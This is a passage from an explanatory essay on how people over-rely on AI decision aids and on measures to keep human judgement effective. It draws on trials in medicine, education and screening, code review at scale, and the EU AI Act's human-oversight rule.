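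Bainbridge worried that the next generation would never acquire the skill. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. The students were learning school mathematics over a few sessions, so the effect may be larger or smaller in professional training.

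### Safety as a property of the whole system

In her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified, so engineers can't establish safety by adding up the reliability of components. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was a brief false signal from the landing legs as they unfolded. Engineers knew this might happen, but the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. More reliable legs, or software that followed its specification more closely, would not have saved the spacecraft. Leveson wants engineers to ask how the whole system, including managers and regulators, keeps its parts within safe limits.

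The Überlingen collision supports her, because an error probability for the pilot would have captured none of the BFU's findings. TCAS had issued its first instructions as designed, and the Tupolev's crew carried out the controller's order promptly. The BFU's list of causes includes the contradictory rules and a company that had for years let one controller work alone at night.

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, makes a related criticism. People constantly adjust what they do because procedures never fit the situation exactly, and in his view these adjustments explain both why things usually go right and why they sometimes go wrong. If so, counting only errors gives a distorted picture, and rules that suppress variation might also prevent the adjustments that keep a plant safe. Hollnagel had himself published one of the methods he was criticising, CREAM, in 1998, and it was among those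 the NRC tested against the crews in Halden.

Engineers can reply that somebody still has to decide whether to license a reactor or pay for a second reviewer. An NRC document quotes the physicist Harold Lewis, who wrote after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that such decisions need a measure of acceptable risk "on as quantitative a basis as the expert community can provide". Without numbers, a regulator would still accept some level of risk, but nobody could check what it was or compare it with the alternatives.

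This reply justifies making estimates, but not treating them as precise. The simulator tests support using them to compare tasks more than to forecast how often people will fail. Leveson's criticism is strongest where an analyst has left out an interaction, such as by multiplying two error rates without accounting for trust. In the factory illustration, the number of missed faults could be anywhere from 50 to 1,000 in 100,000, because the degree of dependence is unknown. A manufacturer that could tolerate 1,000 can use the machine and the reviewer without knowing more, but one that could tolerate only 200 has to find out how the reviewer behaves when the machine has missed a fault.

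## Designing work around judgement that cannot be written down

A manufacturer that finds its reviewer too dependent on the inspection machine can change when she sees the machine's result, what else appears on her screen and which parts she checks without help, even though it cannot change her judgement directly. Researchers have tested many such measures, and the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had mixed results.

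### Who judges first

The simplest measure is to have the person record her judgement before she sees the machine's, which protects her intuition. A doctor who has already read the machine's estimate of 5 per cent may think a patient looks tired when she would otherwise have thought he looked gravely ill, and nobody could later reconstruct what she would have thought.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the order of work with trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI advice was misleading, and they did not know which half. In one scenario, a student rarely volunteered answers but took notes and finished the tasks. The misleading advice was to treat the silence as a lack of engagement and call on students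 at random.

| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right when the advice was good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who saw misleading advice before judging did worse than a group without AI, while those who judged first did about as well as that group. When the advice was good, those who judged first still changed a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5 per cent of cases.

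The gain would be smaller with a better adviser. In this trial, judging first added 16.2 percentage points when the advice was misleading and subtracted 1 point when it was good. If only 5 per cent of the advice were wrong, the net effect would be 0.05 × 16.2 − 0.95 × 1, or about −0.1 points. The 1-point loss is uncertain, because the data fit anything from a small gain to a loss of roughly 12 points.

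Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. On written cases, physicians using only ordinary resources scored 75 per cent on average. Those who gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's scored 82 per cent, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85 per cent, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so starting from its answer was unlikely to lower most physicians' scores by much.

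The physicians in the trial also influenced the AI. It was supposed to analyse each case independently, but physicians who went first gave it their own assessments along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, and 3 per cent when the AI did. A physician who took that agreement as confirmation would have been counting her own opinion twice. A hospital can prevent this by storing the AI's answer before the AI receives the physician's assessment.

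Participants in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* volunteered that they would prefer a physician to form a view before seeing the AI's. Their preference is a reason for hospitals to consider this order, but not evidence that it improves diagnoses. The practical objection is lack of time, as suggested by the title of *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on such measures.

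### Prompts that interrupt acceptance

People often choose between their own answer and the machine's without noticing. A cognitive forcing function interrupts them, for example by asking why the machine might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. The steps that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating.

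*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later, less encouraging experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence using an AI's recommendations. Three different forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, forcing steps are least effective for the people who most need them.

Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, some with deliberate errors. They prompted one group to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third to do both. A fourth group had no prompt. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than the "what if" group, but its advantage over the group with no prompt could have been chance. Participants rated the combination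 as the most helpful even though it brought no significant improvement either, so asking staff whether a prompt helps them is a poor way to test it.

In a further analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, the assumptions group ranks last for accuracy and the tasks with errors appear easier than those without. Both results reverse the raw ones, as would happen if right and wrong answers had been coded the wrong way round. Until somebody checks this, the experiment is weak support for any of the prompts.

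### Stated doubt, several answers and handing over

A machine can also indicate which of its answers deserve less trust. This helps people with the hardest part of partial trust, deciding which answers to rely on. But showing uncertainty can also lead people to reject correct answers. In the randomised trial *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked whether mock prescriptions contained the correct drug. When the AI displayed its uncertainty, they were more likely to reject a correct drug, even though it had advised them to accept it, than when it gave only an answer or when they worked alone. When it gave only an answer, they tended to over-rely on it.

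Offering several candidate answers leaves the final choice to the person's judgement. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than physicians without AI (95 per cent confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0). Those who received the model's standard output were 5.0 points more accurate (−1.8 to 11.8). Neither gain was statistically significant, and the scoring favoured the list because a case counted as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere among the top five.

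Handing cases over has better support. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one read the rest. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from handing cases over. The approach is weakest when the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that contains a cancer, because only one radiologist then reads it, and the score gives that radiologist a reason to expect nothing.

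Probability-graded alarms apply the same idea to warnings. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 hospital patients will deteriorate, and a single alarm sounds for 18 of them and for 102 others. Only 15 per cent of the alarms are right, so nurses may start to ignore them. The hospital could divide the same alarms into two levels:

| Alarm | Real | False | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 8 | 60% |
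| Amber | 6 | 94 | 6% |

A nurse can now run to every red alarm and look in on amber patients when she has time. In a laboratory experiment that Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey published in 2014, people with graded alarms trusted and followed them more, and did better both at responding to alarms and at a second task. But a third of the real cases in this example are amber, and nurses who learn to ignore amber will miss them.

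### Explanations and three kinds of intuition

Designers hope that experts will catch a machine's mistakes by comparing its reasons with what they know. This can work when the reasons are easy to check. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations did the most to stop people accepting wrong suggestions, while partial ones, which were meant to make people think harder, did less. A doctor cannot check a diagnosis the way anyone can check a path, by adding up the lengths. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations can raise trust in wrong answers.

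Expertise only partly protects people against wrong AI answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only an answer and that answer was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public 75.5 per cent. When the AI added written reasoning, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while making decisions with an AI. The paper uses "intuition" broadly, to include beliefs that people can explain. Most participants were highly educated and familiar with AI. Half guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases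 with an AI that was correct on 10 of them.

The participants used three kinds of intuition to overrule the AI:

- **About the outcome.** One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored the AI's prediction.
- **About the features.** Some disagreed with the weight that the AI gave to a fact, such as a person's age.
- **About the AI's limits.** Some noticed signs that a prediction was unreliable, such as the AI's mistakes on similar people.

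For half of the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, it showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with AI and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

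Feature weights made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". When the AI was wrong, people who had already identified someone's profession correctly kept their answer 41 per cent of the time with feature weights and 75 per cent with similar cases. If the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, participants had an obvious reason to doubt it, and sometimes they learned a new cue from the comparison. But similar cases also made them somewhat less likely to accept the AI's corrections of their mistakes.

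Chen and colleagues call these numbers exploratory. The sample was small, and thinking aloud may have made people more careful than usual. Other experiments have found feature weights more useful than examples. Still, the results suggest a way to use an intuition without formalising it. A doctor who is shown two past patients' cases can judge whether her current patient resembles them, even if she cannot say how.

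### When the doctor is 70 per cent sure

Programs usually treat what a person enters as fact. A doctor filling in a form may have to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a patient's stools are black and tarry, a sign of bleeding. If the doctor thinks they probably are, but knows that iron tablets can also darken stools, either answer overstates the doctor's certainty.

Suppose that the program gives a 20 per cent chance of a serious bleed if she ticks "yes" and 4 per cent if she ticks "no". If she could instead enter that she is 70 per cent sure, the program could combine the two figures:

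0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 4% = 15.2%

Under the hospital rules from the earlier example, "yes" would keep the man overnight, "no" would send him home, and the combined figure would send him home with a blood test the next day. The formula doesn't require her to explain why she is 70 per cent sure.

It does require her 70 per cent to reflect how often she is right. Trainees in Yan's trial reported an average confidence of 77 out of 100 when they were right, but still 63 to 65 when they were wrong. When the advice was misleading, they were overconfident by 17 points on average if they had judged first and by 32 if they had not. A hospital could correct for a stable bias by comparing each doctor's past estimates with what happened. Programs also have to learn to use these estimates. Katherine Collins and colleagues found in 2023 that image-recognition models designed to accept human corrections handled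 uncertain ones poorly, and that training with uncertain labels could help.

### Practice with and without the machine

People who see only a machine's successes cannot learn what its failures look like. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, and on these accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

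One remedy is to include wrong answers in training. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not completely. The failures have to resemble real ones, so trainers need new examples whenever the program changes. Trainers who include too many failures may teach people to doubt good advice.

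A team can also practise doubt by holding a premortem, a method devised by Gary Klein in which members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. This makes it acceptable to voice a worry they could not defend with an argument. Klein and two colleagues reported in 2010 that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful only if the plan was worse than people thought, and the experiment did not test whether premortems produce better plans.

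Working without the machine is meant to preserve the skill itself, which the Polish endoscopists may have begun to lose within months. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. It is unclear how many unaided cases a doctor would need, and any harm from the practice would fall on her patients. She may also learn more from the aided cases if she thinks them through, since *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that people retained knowledge only when they actively considered a recommendation.

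### Observable, predictable and directable

These measures all add to a task whose division between person and machine is already fixed. Erik Hollnagel and the American engineer David Woods have argued since the 1980s that designers should start by considering the person and machine as a single unit. They call this unit a joint cognitive system and judge it by how well it keeps control of a situation.

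Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014, turns this into a procedure. The designer lists every part of the task, who could do it and how the other partner could help, then works out what each would need from the other. The needs fall under three headings. In the emergency department, they would look like this:

- **Observable.** The doctor can see which nine items the program used and that none of them concerns painkillers. The program has a field in which she can record them.
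- **Predictable.** She knows on which patients the program tends to fail, and the hospital tells her before a new version arrives.
- **Directable.** She can correct an item or tell the program to ignore a faulty blood result, and get a new estimate.

Her intuition only partly meets these demands, because she can record that she is worried but not why. A record of how often her past worries proved right can partly replace the missing reason. If patients who worried her had serious bleeds three times as often as similar patients who did not worry her, her colleagues can use her worry to estimate a patient's risk without knowing what prompted it.

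Johnson's team used the method to prepare a robot and its operators for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a difficult American government contest, and came second in 2015. One team's result is not enough to determine how much the method contributed.

Task design also includes rewards. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), the usual rewards encourage people to copy the AI, and paying them for independent decisions can counteract this. Rewards that adapted during the work reduced over-reliance and improved the joint results, whereas fixed rewards led people to pursue the payment at the expense of the task. In *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence*, Koon (2025) makes the more radical suggestion that AI should offer relevant information and ways of reasoning but leave the conclusion to the person. He has not tested this in a trial, and it would waste the machine's answer whenever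 that answer is better than the person's.

### When there is more to check than people can read

Most of these measures assume that someone has time to consider each answer. Ghosh and colleagues point out that people now have to review long drafts and multi-step plans, and judge whether the AI took the right approach at all. The problem is clearest with code, which AI can write much faster than people can read it.

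Suppose AI writes 100 changes to a company's software each day and five of them contain a serious fault. The reviewers have ten hours in total. The detection rates in the table are invented.

| How they spend the ten hours | Chance of noticing a fault they look at | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes each on 40 changes picked at random | 80% | 1.6 of 5 |
| 6 minutes each on all 100 | 30% | 1.5 of 5 |
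| 15 minutes each on the 40 riskiest, which contain 4 of the faults | 80% | 3.2 of 5 |

If the AI's output doubles and the reviewers still check 40 changes a day at random, they will catch the same 1.6 faults a day, but the number that get past them will rise from 3.4 to 8.4. Better judgement cannot make up for this, because even reviewers who found every fault in the changes they checked would catch only two of the ten.

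A reviewer can still judge first, in a modified form. She cannot write her own version of every change, but she can write tests in advance that any correct version must pass, and a computer can run them on all 200 changes. The tests cover only what she has put into words. She may still need intuition to judge whether the code will be easy to maintain or solves the wrong problem, so a sensible company would save her time for those questions and for the riskiest changes.

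### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law makes some of this compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. The provider, usually the developer, must deliver the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
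- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule it
- stop it safely

The measures must be proportionate to the risk. If a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

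None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The second date would probably apply to the doctor's program, since a commentary on Mondaq places AI in medical devices in the Annex I group. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

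The duty concerning automation bias is unusual because it refers to a state of mind that should last through thousands of routine decisions. Law often refers to states of mind, but in a murder trial, for example, the court has to establish intent for one past act, and it infers this from what the accused did. Awareness of automation bias may also make no difference to decisions, since a doctor can pass a test on it and still accept a wrong answer from a machine later that day.

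The wording avoids part of the problem by requiring providers to *enable* awareness, not requiring anyone to be aware. Providers can easily document compliance with a warning or a training module, but the duty is weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects two causes of over-reliance, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. For example, even an excellent warning may do little in a hospital that gives its doctors 90 seconds per patient. The 2026 regulation also softened a related duty on AI literacy. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff are sufficiently AI-literate, only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy.

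A law could instead regulate behaviour, which is easier to observe than attitude. It might require hospitals to insert known errors into a program's output during doctors' training and report how many the doctors catch. But a doctor who rejected everything would catch them all, so the hospital would also have to report how much good advice its doctors reject. Regulators would then need to decide how many wrongly rejected answers are acceptable for each error caught, and this differs between a bleed and a sprained ankle. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of appropriate reliance that a regulator could adopt. For now, a duty to collect and review the evidence seems easier to enforce than a required attitude or a fixed score.

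### A log for the doctor and the program

The hospital could combine the better-supported measures for patients with a suspected bleed:

1. The program stores its estimate before the doctor enters an opinion.
2. She examines the man and records her own probability, 60 per cent. She marks whether it rests on a fact, on an impression she cannot explain, or on both.
3. The program's 5 per cent appears, with its nine inputs and two similar past patients whose outcomes are known.
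4. The two estimates would lead to different decisions, so the screen asks what she knows that the program does not. She types "painkillers for weeks". If they had led to the same decision, the screen would have asked nothing.
5. She decides.
6. After 30 days, the hospital finds out what happened to him, wherever he was treated.

For a random tenth of patients, the program's estimate stays hidden unless it exceeds a safety limit. These cases keep her in practice and provide a comparison.

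| What to log | What the hospital can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Her first probability | Whether she is calibrated, and whether her estimates drift towards the program's |
| Fact, impression or both | How often her unexplained worries are right |
| The program's estimate, inputs and version | Whether its errors change after an update |
| Her final decision and typed reason | When she switches, and which facts the form lacks |
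| Time taken | What the extra steps cost |
| Outcome after 30 days, including for patients sent home | Who was right |
| Whether the estimate was hidden | Whether the program helps, and whether she is losing skill |

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a similar sequence in an experiment and also asks people again, after the advice, how confident they are. This second question would reveal a doctor who keeps her answer but begins to doubt it. The analysis should concentrate on disagreements because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

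Suppose the hospital logs 2,000 patients in a year, and its doctors and the program disagree about 200 of them. The doctors keep their own answer 120 times and are right in 78 of those cases (65 per cent). They switch 80 times and are right in 56 (70 per cent). Both figures are above half, so the final decisions are more accurate than either the doctors or the program alone. In the 200 disagreements, the final decisions are right 134 times, the doctors' first answers 102 times and the program's answers 98 times. Switching in 80 randomly chosen cases would have given about 100 right answers.

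The hospital must also look at which decisions were right. Suppose that 40 of the 200 patients had a serious bleed, and that the doctors' first answers correctly admitted 25 of them and correctly discharged 77 other patients. At the earlier values of 5 for a correct admission and 1 for a correct discharge, those answers were worth 25 × 5 + 77 = 202. If the 134 correct final decisions include 32 of the bleeds, they are worth 262, and half-trust is helping. If they include only 15, they are worth 194, and the patients would have been better off if the doctors had not looked at the program.

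The hospital can learn little about any one doctor from these totals. If she kept her own answer in 20 disagreements and was right in 13, her true rate of being right could plausibly be from 44 to 86 per cent. The typed reasons may be useful sooner. If "painkillers" keeps appearing in cases where the doctors were right and the program was wrong, the hospital can add a field for them.
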